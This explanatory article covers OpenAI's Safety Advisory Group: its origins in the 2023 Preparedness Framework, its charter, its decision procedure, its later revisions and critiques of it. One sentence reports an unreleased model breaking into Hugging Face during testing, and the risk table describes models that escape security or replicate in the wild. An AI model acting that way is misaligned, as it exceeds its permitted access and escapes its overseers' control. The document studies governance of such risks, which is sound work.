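# The Creation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group in the December 2023 Preparedness Framework

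## Why OpenAI set up the group: from the Preparedness team to the framework

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a committee of staff from across OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It assesses evidence that an AI model could cause a catastrophe and recommends what to do about it. The chief executive then decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. OpenAI created the group on 18 December 2023 in the first, "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on the most serious risks from its most capable models.

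### The policy OpenAI promised in October 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading AI developers made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. That autumn, before hosting an international AI Safety Summit, the British government asked several companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. One area, listed in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), was "responsible capability scaling", a framework for managing risk as a company's models grow more capable.

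OpenAI replied on 26 October. In the same month it announced a new team, Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, an MIT researcher who had joined the company earlier that year. OpenAI said the team would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks, and would write and maintain a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". It promised that this policy would explain how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, lay out a range of protective actions, and establish "a governance structure for accountability and oversight". That phrase is the earliest public reference to what became the SAG. OpenAI did not say who would belong to the structure or whether it would be a committee.

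The promise had a precedent in the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic, a rival developer, published in September 2023 with help from ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. FAS's *Scaling AI Safely* finds OpenAI's eventual framework structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline for such policies. OpenAI deliberately avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy", saying that a model's capabilities can jump without a great increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms.

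Outsiders had little to judge at this point. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, an essay written after the summit, criticized OpenAI's submission because it "does not commit them to anything": it contained no numbers and did not specify what would trigger what. Matthew Gray, who compared the companies' submissions for MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), held off on ranking OpenAI's plan against Anthropic's because only Anthropic's policy had been published.

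OpenAI already had one body that ruled on releases. In its summit document, OpenAI (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main partner, which had to approve any deployment by either company of a model above a certain capability threshold. GPT-4 was the first model above that threshold. The board ruled only on deployment, not on whether to train a model. OpenAI wrote that it would use lessons from the GPT-4 review to design the new policy. By the autumn of 2023, the company knew of the gap in the board's remit and had promised a governance structure that also covered development.

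OpenAI later edited the summit document, which limits its value as evidence. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, is dated 26 October 2023 and uses the name "Preparedness Framework" throughout. But MIRI's post of 31 October quotes the sentence explaining the policy's name, and there the name is "Risk-Informed Development Policy". *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* also quotes two passages with the abbreviation "RDP" where the archived copy has the new name. The archived copy therefore gives the false impression that the framework had its final name before the board crisis. The promise of a governance structure is better supported because it also appears in the announcement of the Preparedness team, where OpenAI left the old name unchanged.

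### Did the board crisis produce the group?

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Madry and two other senior researchers resigned that night, Victor and Efrati reported in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*. On 21 November the company agreed to take Altman and Brockman back. Madry returned too, according to a Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lays Out Plan For Dealing With Dangers of AI*. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board, and Fortune (2023) named their replacements as Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers.

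Four weeks later OpenAI published a policy that gave the board an explicit right to overturn the chief executive's decisions on safety. Many readers linked the policy to the leadership crisis, and the newsletter item *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* described the company as "retrenching after its November leadership shakeup".

The dates rule out the strong version of this reading, because OpenAI had set up the Preparedness team, commissioned the policy and promised a governance structure about three weeks before the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for a committee of the new board. In the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and not to concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. OpenAI announced several governance reforms alongside the summary,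 including a whistleblower hotline and new board committees, but the SAG was not among them.

That account deserves some caution because OpenAI published only a summary, which, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, never explained where the loss of trust came from. Part of the cause may involve the SAG's predecessor. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman had not told the board. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, described a similar incident in the later lawsuit between Elon Musk and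 Altman. According to AI Directory, a thin secondary source, she testified that Altman had wrongly claimed a new model did not need the Deployment Safety Board's review.

If these accounts are right, the old board's distrust grew partly out of not knowing what a safety committee had decided. The beta framework addresses this problem by giving the board the documentation without its having to ask. That clause may not have come from the crisis, since the trouble over GPT-4 dated from a year earlier and a policy team studying "lessons" from the Deployment Safety Board could have drawn this one anyway. Anthropic's September policy had also already given its board a role, requiring it to approve the safety rules for a more dangerous class of models before the company could train them.

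Mądry's two public appearances in December narrow the gap a little. On 6 December, Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told the Senate AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and outside experts, that OpenAI was developing a "Preparedness Framework". The statement lists five elements, the last of which is a still unnamed internal advisory body that would bring together expertise from across the company and "inform safety decisions". All five reappear in the published framework in the same order, often in the same words. Unlike the statement, the framework specifies that the body would inform the decisions of OpenAI's leadership and board. The board's role may still have been under discussion on 6 December, but it is equally possible that the two-page statement left it out for brevity.

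In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk that the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI published with the date 9 December, Madry (2023) spoke of a "safety advisory group" with people from product and research as well as the safety teams. The framework was by then getting its "finishing touches", and Madry said the whole company had helped shape its governance section. OpenAI published the framework on 18 December.

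The Senate statement came fifteen days after Altman's return. OpenAI could have added a committee to the draft in that time, and no published source shows what the draft looked like in October or early November. It is therefore unknown whether OpenAI had already planned the SAG, or what, if anything, the crisis changed in it. OpenAI would probably have set up some such group anyway, given the Deployment Safety Board and the October promise. If the crisis did change something, it was most likely the right of OpenAI's board to reverse decisions, but that is a guess.

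### Where Preparedness stood among the safety teams

OpenAI already had two teams working on the safety of its models, and in his talk Madry placed Preparedness between them. Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, while Superalignment worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness would cover the remaining risk, which Madry described as bad people doing bad things with AI.

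Preparedness differed from Safety Systems in how far ahead it looked. Safety Systems dealt with the misuse of products already on the market, as McKay explains in *OpenAI Outlines "Preparedness Framework" to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, while Preparedness was to measure how much harm bad actors could do with each new model and forecast how that would change. Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, looked furthest ahead. OpenAI had given it four years to work out how to make AI systems much smarter than people act as their developers intend, and had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023.

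The framework also did not keep neatly to this scheme. Preparedness took on testing whether a model could copy itself out of OpenAI's servers or carry out AI research alone, and those dangers belong at least as much to the bad-AI end of Madry's spectrum. In practice, Preparedness would measure the risks and call on the other teams for remedies. The arrangement did not last long. In May 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman had dismantled the company's AI safety team (Superalignment). Altman later moved Madry to a research project and, as NDTV reported, handed Preparedness to Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng.

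### What the framework asks the company to measure

The SAG's work concerns catastrophic risk, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. The definition includes existential risk but is not limited to it. OpenAI did not specify how many people count as "many".

Preparedness tracks such risks in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, the ability of a model to act on its own. Each category has four levels. "Low" means that the risk is not yet a significant problem. The other three have specific thresholds, abridged here:

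| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time needed | Develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or executes a whole operation from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
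| CBRN | Gives experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating one | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or completes the production cycle without human help |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human-written content | Matches someone able to shift opinion across a country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
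| Model autonomy | Chains varied actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and replicates in the wild, escapes under existing security, or conducts AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to revise them. It also expected to have missed some kinds of catastrophic risk, so the Preparedness team must also look for "unknown unknowns" that fit none of the four categories. One early effort was a public competition for plausible ways to misuse AI, which drew hundreds of entries. About 70% of the entrants stressed persuasion, which was already one of the four categories. OpenAI nonetheless dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out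 this change. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* keeps the SAG and now ties its rules to two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

The Preparedness team records each model's risk levels in a Scorecard, which gives a pre-mitigation and a post-mitigation level for each category. The pre-mitigation level comes from testing the model without safety measures, including versions that OpenAI has trained further for a particular misuse to see the worst the model can do. The post-mitigation level comes from the same tests with safety measures in place. OpenAI committed to testing before, during and after training, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubles. The published Scorecard is only a template. Its sample model scores "medium" on persuasion before mitigation and "low" after, with the placeholder "X% vs Y%" for the supporting results.

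Three rules, the safety baselines, attach consequences to these levels:

- **Security.** If a model reaches "high" in any category before mitigation, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must harden its security by that time, so that nobody can steal the model and strip off its safeguards.
- **Deployment.** OpenAI may deploy a model only if its post-mitigation level is "medium" or below.
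- **Further development.** OpenAI may go on developing a model only if its post-mitigation level is "high" or below. Work that makes the model safer may continue regardless.

If a new model could guide a biology undergraduate through making a pathogen, its pre-mitigation risk in the CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) category would be "high", and OpenAI would have to secure the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy of it. If refusals and filters reduce the risk to "medium", the company may release the model. Otherwise, it may continue training the model but not release it, although OpenAI notes that limiting release to trusted parties might count as a mitigation. For "critical" risks, OpenAI also requires dependable evidence that the model will not start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to.

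The tests yield percentages, and somebody has to judge whether a given percentage amounts to "high", whether a set of filters brings the risk down to "medium", and whether a forecast is solid enough to act on. Madry raised this issue in the December talk, asking how the company would "make a decision to kind of activate the baseline". OpenAI gave the SAG the job of weighing that evidence.

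## The group's charter, members and appointment

The SAG's charter fills about half a page of the beta framework, and a few more duties appear elsewhere in the document. OpenAI said the group's purpose was to help leadership and the board be "best prepared for the safety decisions they need to make".

### What the members have to do

The members' main duty is to "evaluate the strength of evidence related to catastrophic risk" and recommend action. They review the Preparedness team's findings but do not run the tests themselves.

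In one of the framework's sample tests, undergraduates with some biology coursework write instructions for developing a biological agent, some with only a search engine and others with a search engine and GPT. The threshold for "high" risk is "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training, but there is no formula for how large an improvement must be to count as meaningful. If the students with GPT did somewhat better, SAG members would have to judge whether the gap was large enough and whether the test resembled anything a real attacker would do.

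OpenAI wanted the group to have "a diversity of perspectives" and enough technical expertise to give nuanced advice. This is sensible because OpenAI itself describes the thresholds as speculative.

The group must also oversee "the assessment of the risk landscape", a duty that goes beyond any single model. Any OpenAI team can propose a change to the framework, such as a new category of risk or a different threshold, and the SAG assesses the proposal, so its members have a say in the rules they apply.

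The SAG maintains a fast-track process for emergencies and calls for safety drills, which are recommended at least once a year. The Preparedness team manages the drills, in which staff rehearse their response to a fast-moving danger. OpenAI wanted the drills to cover how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture", an unusually frank admission that commercial pressure could distort a safety decision. The SAG also sets how often independent auditors check the Scorecard evaluations, though leadership and the board can also request an audit.

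### "As targeted and non-disruptive as possible"

Under the charter, members should look for remedies that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" without compromising safety. Pausing deployment or development is the last resort, "but potentially necessary".

This means that if a model gives too much help with pathogens, members should first consider training it to refuse those requests, removing the relevant material from its training data, or limiting access to trusted users. They should recommend a pause only if such measures would not be enough. OpenAI rated each category of risk separately, partly so that a problem in one area would not require "broader, more disruptive actions".

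There is a decent case for the instruction. Leadership is more likely to accept a narrow remedy because it disrupts the company less, and a group that called for a pause at every worrying result would soon be ignored. The safety baselines also limit how far members can accommodate the company, because they prohibit further development of a model that remains at "critical" risk after mitigation, however disruptive stopping would be.

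In borderline cases, which are the ones that need a committee, the instruction favors a member who wants to continue with an extra filter over one who wants a pause. The member who wants a pause has to show that nothing milder would work, using tests from a field that OpenAI itself called nascent. The phrase "while not compromising safety" is supposed to correct for this, but OpenAI did not tell the group how to judge whether a mitigation compromises safety or which way to lean when the evidence is unclear.

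### Appointment, rotation and the Chair

OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and Chair "in consultation with the BoD" (the board of directors), "as is common for important roles in general". Under this clause, directors can object to a candidate but cannot block one. The board also has a general power to reverse decisions, but OpenAI did not say whether that power covers appointments.

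Membership rotates yearly. Leadership may reappoint people to preserve knowledge and experience, and OpenAI set no limit on how often. Rotation should bring in new perspectives, but it also makes each member's seat depend, once a year, on the person whose plans the member has been reviewing. A member who spent the year recommending delays could lose the seat without explanation. The charter would not prevent this, though no public evidence suggests that it has happened.

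The Chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". OpenAI expected this role to rotate too, but set no term for it in 2023. It also did not specify when a final decision is "needed", so the Chair might only break deadlocks or might settle every question after hearing from the other members. The framework's two worked examples differ on this. In one, the Chair accepts the evidence for a new risk level, and in the other, the SAG as a whole agrees with it.

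Much of what a committee's rules usually contain is missing:

- the number of members, and how many must take part for a recommendation to count
- a voting rule
- the qualifications a member needs
- protection against removal
- a rule for members with a stake in the outcome
- a public list of who belongs

The lack of a voting rule matters mainly because the Chair could send leadership a recommendation that most members oppose. The framework does not require the Chair to attach those members' objections, so the board would learn of the disagreement only if someone recorded it in the documents that directors receive.

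Directors are supposed to oversee the chief executive's decisions, and they depend largely on the SAG's reading of the evidence to do so. It therefore matters a good deal to them whether the chief executive chose the SAG's members and can replace them. The gaps are easier to defend in the SAG's role as an adviser to the chief executive, because an internal advisory group can work well on informal habits if the chief executive is free to ignore it anyway. The framework was also a beta version, which partly excuses the gaps.

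### Who sits on the group

The best account of the intended membership comes from Madry's December 2023 talk. He described "a representation of all of the company" that would include people from Superalignment, Safety Systems, Preparedness, product and research, and everyone else "integral to the mission". The published charter reserves no seats for any team, so Leadership can change the balance between safety staff and other members without amending it.

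Sandhini Agarwal seems to be the only member or Chair of the SAG whom OpenAI or any established outlet has named. An OpenAI spokesperson identified her as Chair in Obsolete's April 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. She had worked at OpenAI for five years and led the group for two months, and the spokesperson said she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". It is therefore unknown outside the company who led the SAG in its first fourteen months, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1. The group was so little known that Obsolete described the 2025 framework as introducing it, sixteen months after OpenAI had created it.

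An audience member at Madry's talk objected that a body made up only of OpenAI employees has "a pretty clear selection bias", because people who choose to work at OpenAI are not a fair sample of opinion about whether its models are safe. The audience member also asked about bringing in outside auditors, either academics or independent AI safety researchers.

Madry called it a good point. He replied that the group's role was to guide internal governance and "operationalize our internal thinking", and that he had never said all its input would come from inside OpenAI. He said the company was helping to build a community of outside testers and auditors, a field that was still very new. He added that he disliked groupthink and expected it from any small set of people with similar experiences, however brilliant, but that "we are aware of that."

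The reply does not quite address the objection, which was that the people who weigh the evidence would all be employees. Outside testers can add to the evidence, and audits can catch a badly run test, but those employees would still weigh the results. They would also set the usual schedule for audits. In its worked examples, OpenAI made the audits conditional on finding "qualified and effective auditors", and it was fair in 2023 to worry about finding them.

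The same concern applies more strongly to product and research staff, but they know things that safety specialists might have to guess at. A product manager may be able to tell that a proposed filter would block half of all legitimate biology questions, and a researcher who helped train a model may know that the testers got less out of it than a skilled user would. A group told to find targeted mitigations needs that knowledge. The teams that must carry out the group's advice will probably also resist it less if they helped write it.

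But these people are also responsible for launches. A delay that a safety researcher can count as a job well done is a missed target for the head of a product, and a researcher on the SAG may have to judge a model they spent a year working on. Safety staff also face this conflict, since they work for the same company and often have a financial stake in it, but they feel it less directly.

OpenAI's later reorganisations have made the two kinds of member less distinct. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that the company's safety teams came under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the change by arguing that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have an earlier role in launch decisions. The argument for putting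 researchers on the SAG is much the same. The reorganisation also means that a member from a safety team may now have a boss who is responsible for research as well.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web, in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying the leaders for each area of risk all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Superalignment has been gone since 2024, so at most two of the three safety teams on Madry's list survive in anything like their original form.

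The mix of members Madry described still seems right for a group whose job is to give practical advice, but the group lacked rules to limit conflicts of interest. Requiring that safety staff hold a majority, or that members step aside when their own model came up, would have kept most of the benefit of the mix and removed much of the conflict.

### How the mandate and the rules changed

By February 2025 OpenAI (2025) was describing the SAG as a body that evaluates "risk levels, thresholds, and mitigation strategies". Two months later the 2025 framework set out its role in more detail. The main differences are these:

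| | Beta framework, December 2023 | 2025 framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Assess evidence, recommend action, oversee the assessment of the risk landscape | Also oversee the framework's design and the company's adherence to it, and review every deployment the framework covers |
| Appointment | By Leadership, in consultation with the board | By Leadership, with no mention of consulting the board |
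| Term | Yearly rotation, reappointment allowed | One year, reappointment allowed |
| Chair | Makes any final decisions needed; role expected to rotate | Unchanged |
| Disruption | Targeted, non-disruptive mitigations; pause as last resort | Same preference, but no general statement about pauses |
| Safety drills | SAG calls for them, ideally at least once a year | OpenAI "deprioritized" them in favour of continuous adversarial testing |
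| Outside views | Third-party audits, on a schedule the SAG sets | SAG may seek independent expert opinion on the evidence |

The 2025 version of the framework gave the SAG authority to make some decisions itself. The SAG approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It makes "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It can also order a "deep dive", a slower and more expensive investigation, if the automated tests do not settle a question. Leadership still makes the final decision on deployment.

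For each deployment that needs safeguards, the SAG can recommend release, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. These options don't include a flat recommendation against release, though the third has that effect until OpenAI meets the group's terms. OpenAI also replaced the old sentence about pausing as a last resort with a firmer rule for "Critical" capabilities, which requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

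As the SAG's powers grew, the board lost its stated role in choosing the group's members. This change may only be tidying, since the beta framework had presented consultation as ordinary practice for important roles, and Leadership can still consult whomever it likes. A board committee also still oversees the decisions that result from the group's work. But the consultation clause was the only formal outside influence on the group's membership, and OpenAI did not list its removal among the key changes at the back of the new document.

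It is also unclear whether the membership narrowed. OpenAI called the SAG a group of "OpenAI leaders" in the framework but a team of "internal safety leaders" in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Taken literally, the second phrase excludes the product and research staff Madry had wanted. The wording may just be loose, though, and nobody outside OpenAI can check without a list of members.

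In May 2026 the SAG gained a role in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Before deploying a model under the framework, OpenAI must record why the remaining risks are acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". The SAG and several executives may also propose changes to the framework, and the legal department runs the process.

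OpenAI assigns legal responsibility for compliance to two of its companies rather than to the SAG. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee compliance. The section on responsibility does not mention the SAG. It refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that contains the appointment rules, so OpenAI's own policy still sets the terms on which members serve.

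People inside the company evidently took the group seriously. In October 2026, the dismissed safety employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, partly to the SAG as a holder of "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

The SAG's rules may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. The company had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. Another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Until a new version replaces it, the April 2025 text governs the SAG, with essentially the same provisions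 on the Chair and yearly terms as in December 2023.

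## How evidence from the Preparedness team becomes a decision

Under the beta framework, evidence of a dangerous capability goes from the Preparedness team to the SAG and then to OpenAI Leadership, in effect the chief executive. The board receives copies along the way. OpenAI described the route in about a page:

1. The Preparedness team tests models, collects reports of misuse and updates the Scorecard. Every month it sends a report to the SAG, Leadership and the board, with any protective measures it thinks the company may need.
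2. If the evidence calls for a change, such as a higher risk level for a model, the team includes a case for it. The SAG assesses the merits of each case.
3. The SAG Chair forwards the case to Leadership with draft next steps and the reasons for them, and copies in the board and the Preparedness team. The next steps might be to approve the new risk level or to speed up security work.
4. Leadership makes the final decision and oversees any safety measures, with the SAG's help if it asks for it.
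5. The board can review the decision, demand more information, reverse the decision or order a different course.

Proposals to change the framework itself follow the same process. The proposer must supply the new wording and a summary of the evidence for and against it, so the SAG should see the objections from the start.

The best feature of the procedure is that directors get the monthly report at the same time as the SAG. If the Chair later played down a worrying result, the directors would already have the testers' own account of it. This only works if directors read a technical report every month and the report stays monthly. The Chair, Leadership and the board can each change how often it is due.

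### Urgent risks, audits and drills

The Preparedness team can request a fast track when a risk can't wait a month, such as when someone discovers a new way of prompting a model that makes it far more dangerous. The SAG then handles the report urgently, and the Chair coordinates an immediate response with Leadership. OpenAI set no deadline for these steps.

Independent auditors check both the Scorecard tests and the safety measures, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the method. Safety drills are meant to build what OpenAI called "muscle memory" for emergencies.

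The SAG sets the audit schedule and calls the drills, but decisions about both follow the standard route, in which the Chair makes a recommendation, Leadership decides, and the board can overrule. If the SAG wants an audit every three months and the chief executive thinks one a year is enough, audits will be yearly unless the board steps in. This is awkward because the audits are partly a check on ratings that the chief executive has approved.

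The 2025 framework is less strict about outside checks. OpenAI promises independent testing of a model's capabilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

### Two scenarios in which everyone agrees

OpenAI ended the beta framework with two worked examples. In one, the Preparedness team uses its monthly report to raise a newly trained model's pre-mitigation risk in persuasion to "high", and makes its case with test results. The SAG Chair accepts the evidence, so two of the safety baselines apply. OpenAI can't release the model until safety measures bring the risk down to "medium", and it must secure the model against thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups.

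The Preparedness team consults other teams and draws up measures, which the SAG endorses. The Chair passes the plan to Leadership for a final decision, and the board gets all the documents. Leadership accepts both the "high" rating and the plan, and the board does not overrule it. The SAG then works with the Preparedness and Security teams to put the baseline measures in place. Further tests show a post-mitigation risk of "medium" for the rest of development, an outside audit confirms this (if OpenAI can find a qualified auditor), and the model is approved.

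The other example concerns cybersecurity. The Preparedness team finds a much more effective prompting technique and forecasts that a model still in training will reach "critical" within six months. It asks for a fast track. The SAG and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has measures to keep the risk at "high" or below. This is stricter than the baseline, which only requires those measures by the time the model reaches "critical".

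OpenAI faced this problem in practice in August 2026, with much less warning. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had tested its forthcoming Astra model "over the past few days" and concluded the previous night that it could not rule out critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating, the company's first.

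The Astra case is decent evidence that OpenAI's leaders will accept a rating that is to their disadvantage. It is less clear how strictly they applied the rule that the rating triggers. The 2025 rule is to "halt further development", which requires more than slowing down. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet given Astra the rating in early August.

Both of OpenAI's examples explain the procedure adequately, but every party in them agrees at every step. Neither example shows what happens when people disagree, which is when the procedure matters most.

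### What if Leadership rejected the SAG's advice?

Suppose the chief executive in the persuasion example wants to release the model at once. Leadership has the final say on changes to the Scorecard, so one option would be to dispute the rating by deciding that the tests were unrealistic and that the model is only "medium". The baselines allow OpenAI to release a "medium" model, so the release would comply on paper.

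The chief executive could instead accept the "high" rating and release the model anyway. That would plainly break the deployment baseline, which has no written exceptions, but only the board could stop it.

The Preparedness team could run more tests and put the results in its next monthly report. It could also request a fast track, which would return the question to the same decision-maker sooner. The board would already have the SAG's reasons, because the Chair shares them when forwarding the case. The SAG could also recommend an outside audit, but the chief executive could reject that recommendation. Neither the team nor the SAG has the right to delay the release or formally appeal to the board, although the framework doesn't prohibit SAG members from contacting a director informally.

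The directors would have the monthly report, the case and the SAG's reasons, and they could reverse the decision or order more safeguards. But they do not have to review the decision, and OpenAI can release the model without waiting for them. If the model came out on Tuesday and the board met on Friday, the directors could order OpenAI to withdraw it but could do nothing about the propaganda people had already made with it.

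A disputed rating would be harder for the board to handle than an open breach. The directors would have to decide whether the chief executive had made an honest technical judgement, and the framework gives them no technical staff of their own. Their best option would probably be to request an independent audit, which the beta framework allows.

### The "filibuster" clause

The Preparedness Framework clarifies that Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation, because the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning to block a decision by prolonging debate.

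The clause lets Leadership make a decision without showing that the SAG is stalling, or even asking for its advice. This goes further than the reasonable aim of stopping an advisory group from blocking a decision by never finishing its advice. OpenAI could have given the group a week to respond instead. If Leadership did bypass the SAG, the Chair might have no case to forward, and the board would have to rely on the monthly report and OpenAI's record of the decision.

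Leadership also approves changes to the framework, so a chief executive who found a baseline inconvenient could approve a weaker one, subject to the board. OpenAI changed the framework in 2025, dropping persuasion on the grounds that it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm. The persuasion example would therefore no longer trigger the procedure.

### Should one person decide?

There is a reasonable case for the design. If a released model turned out to be helping attackers, somebody would have to act within hours, and the filibuster clause would then favor caution by letting the chief executive withdraw the model without waiting for a committee. Having one decision-maker also makes responsibility clear, whereas members of a committee with a veto could blame each other for a bad release. A veto might weaken the SAG, since Leadership appoints its members and would have more reason to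 pick agreeable ones. The board also gets the documents without having to ask, so the chief executive would find it difficult to hide a disagreement.

But the argument from speed only supports a power to stop things quickly. Releasing a model is rarely an emergency, and a delay of a few days mostly costs money. The chief executive can decide alone to pause a model or to release one against the SAG's advice. OpenAI could have kept the power to pause as it is and required the agreement of the SAG or the board for such a release.

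The argument from accountability depends on the board being willing to overrule the chief executive. That was a lot to assume in December 2023, because most of the directors who had dismissed Altman had just lost their seats. A rule that treated stopping and releasing differently would have kept most of the benefits of a single decision-maker and relied less on the directors' willingness to overrule Altman.

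### What the framework guarantees

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in the later version of the policy. It uses affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do, to sort the framework's provisions by strength. A provision might "demand" an action, leaving no alternative, or only "request", "encourage" or "allow" it. The paper also compares the risks OpenAI tracks with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature.

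They concluded that the framework guarantees no safety practice at all. Most of their findings also apply to the beta text:

| Finding about the 2025 framework | Does it apply to the beta framework? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and demands none | Broadly, though the beta framework also tracked persuasion and nuclear and radiological threats |
| It encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities | Yes, in that OpenAI explicitly permitted release at "medium" after mitigation |
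| The chief executive can reject the SAG's advice or bypass the group | Yes, in almost the same words |
| OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model | No, OpenAI added this in 2025 |

The finding about the chief executive is the strongest, because it follows directly from the filibuster clause. The claim that OpenAI "demands" nothing is weaker. It depends partly on the observation that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of every voluntary policy and so can't be used to tell a strict one from a loose one.

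"Encourages" also seems too strong a word for the treatment of "medium" models. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels in 2025, saying they had played no operational part in its work. The company can therefore release such models without extra safeguards, which is closer to what Coggins and colleagues call "allowing". Their example is o1, which OpenAI released after rating it "medium" for persuasion and for biological and chemical risks. Since o1 came out before April 2025, it is an example of the beta framework in use.

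To relax its safeguards under the provision on competitors, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released such a model, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions have some value, but OpenAI would itself judge whether it had met most of them.

Coggins and colleagues made one clear mistake when they wrote that Altman, the chief executive, "currently co-leads" the board committee that oversees these decisions. They cited an announcement from May 2024, but Altman had left the committee by September 2024, a year before their paper. Their wider worry about the board still stands, since they also pointed out that the directors tried and failed to hold him to account in 2023.

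### The Preparedness team after Madry

For about nine months, Madry ran the team that supplied the SAG's evidence. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI told staff in mid-July 2024 that it had reassigned him. Reuters (2024) reported that Altman confirmed the move on 23 July. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* described his new job as focused on AI reasoning.

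Altman said Quiñonero Candela and Weng were taking over "in the meanwhile". Reuters had first relayed a report that the researcher Tejal Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work. Both accounts may be right if Patwardhan handled the daily work under the two executives. By April 2025 Quiñonero Candela had also left the team, and an OpenAI spokesperson was describing preparedness work as spread across multiple teams.

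The dispute in August 2026 over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team is therefore partly about a name. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report after OpenAI denied it, but as The Next Web noted, both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk.

The arrangement still matters for the SAG. Under the beta framework, a single team had to combine all the evidence in its monthly report and look for dangers outside the framework's categories. If specialists in separate teams each watch their own area, someone has to be responsible for dangers that fall between those areas, and that may now be Jain, the head of safety. Disbanding the team would not have broken OpenAI's current rules, because the 2025 framework replaced the monthly report with reports on each model and does not name a team to write them.

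### The board's Safety and Security Committee

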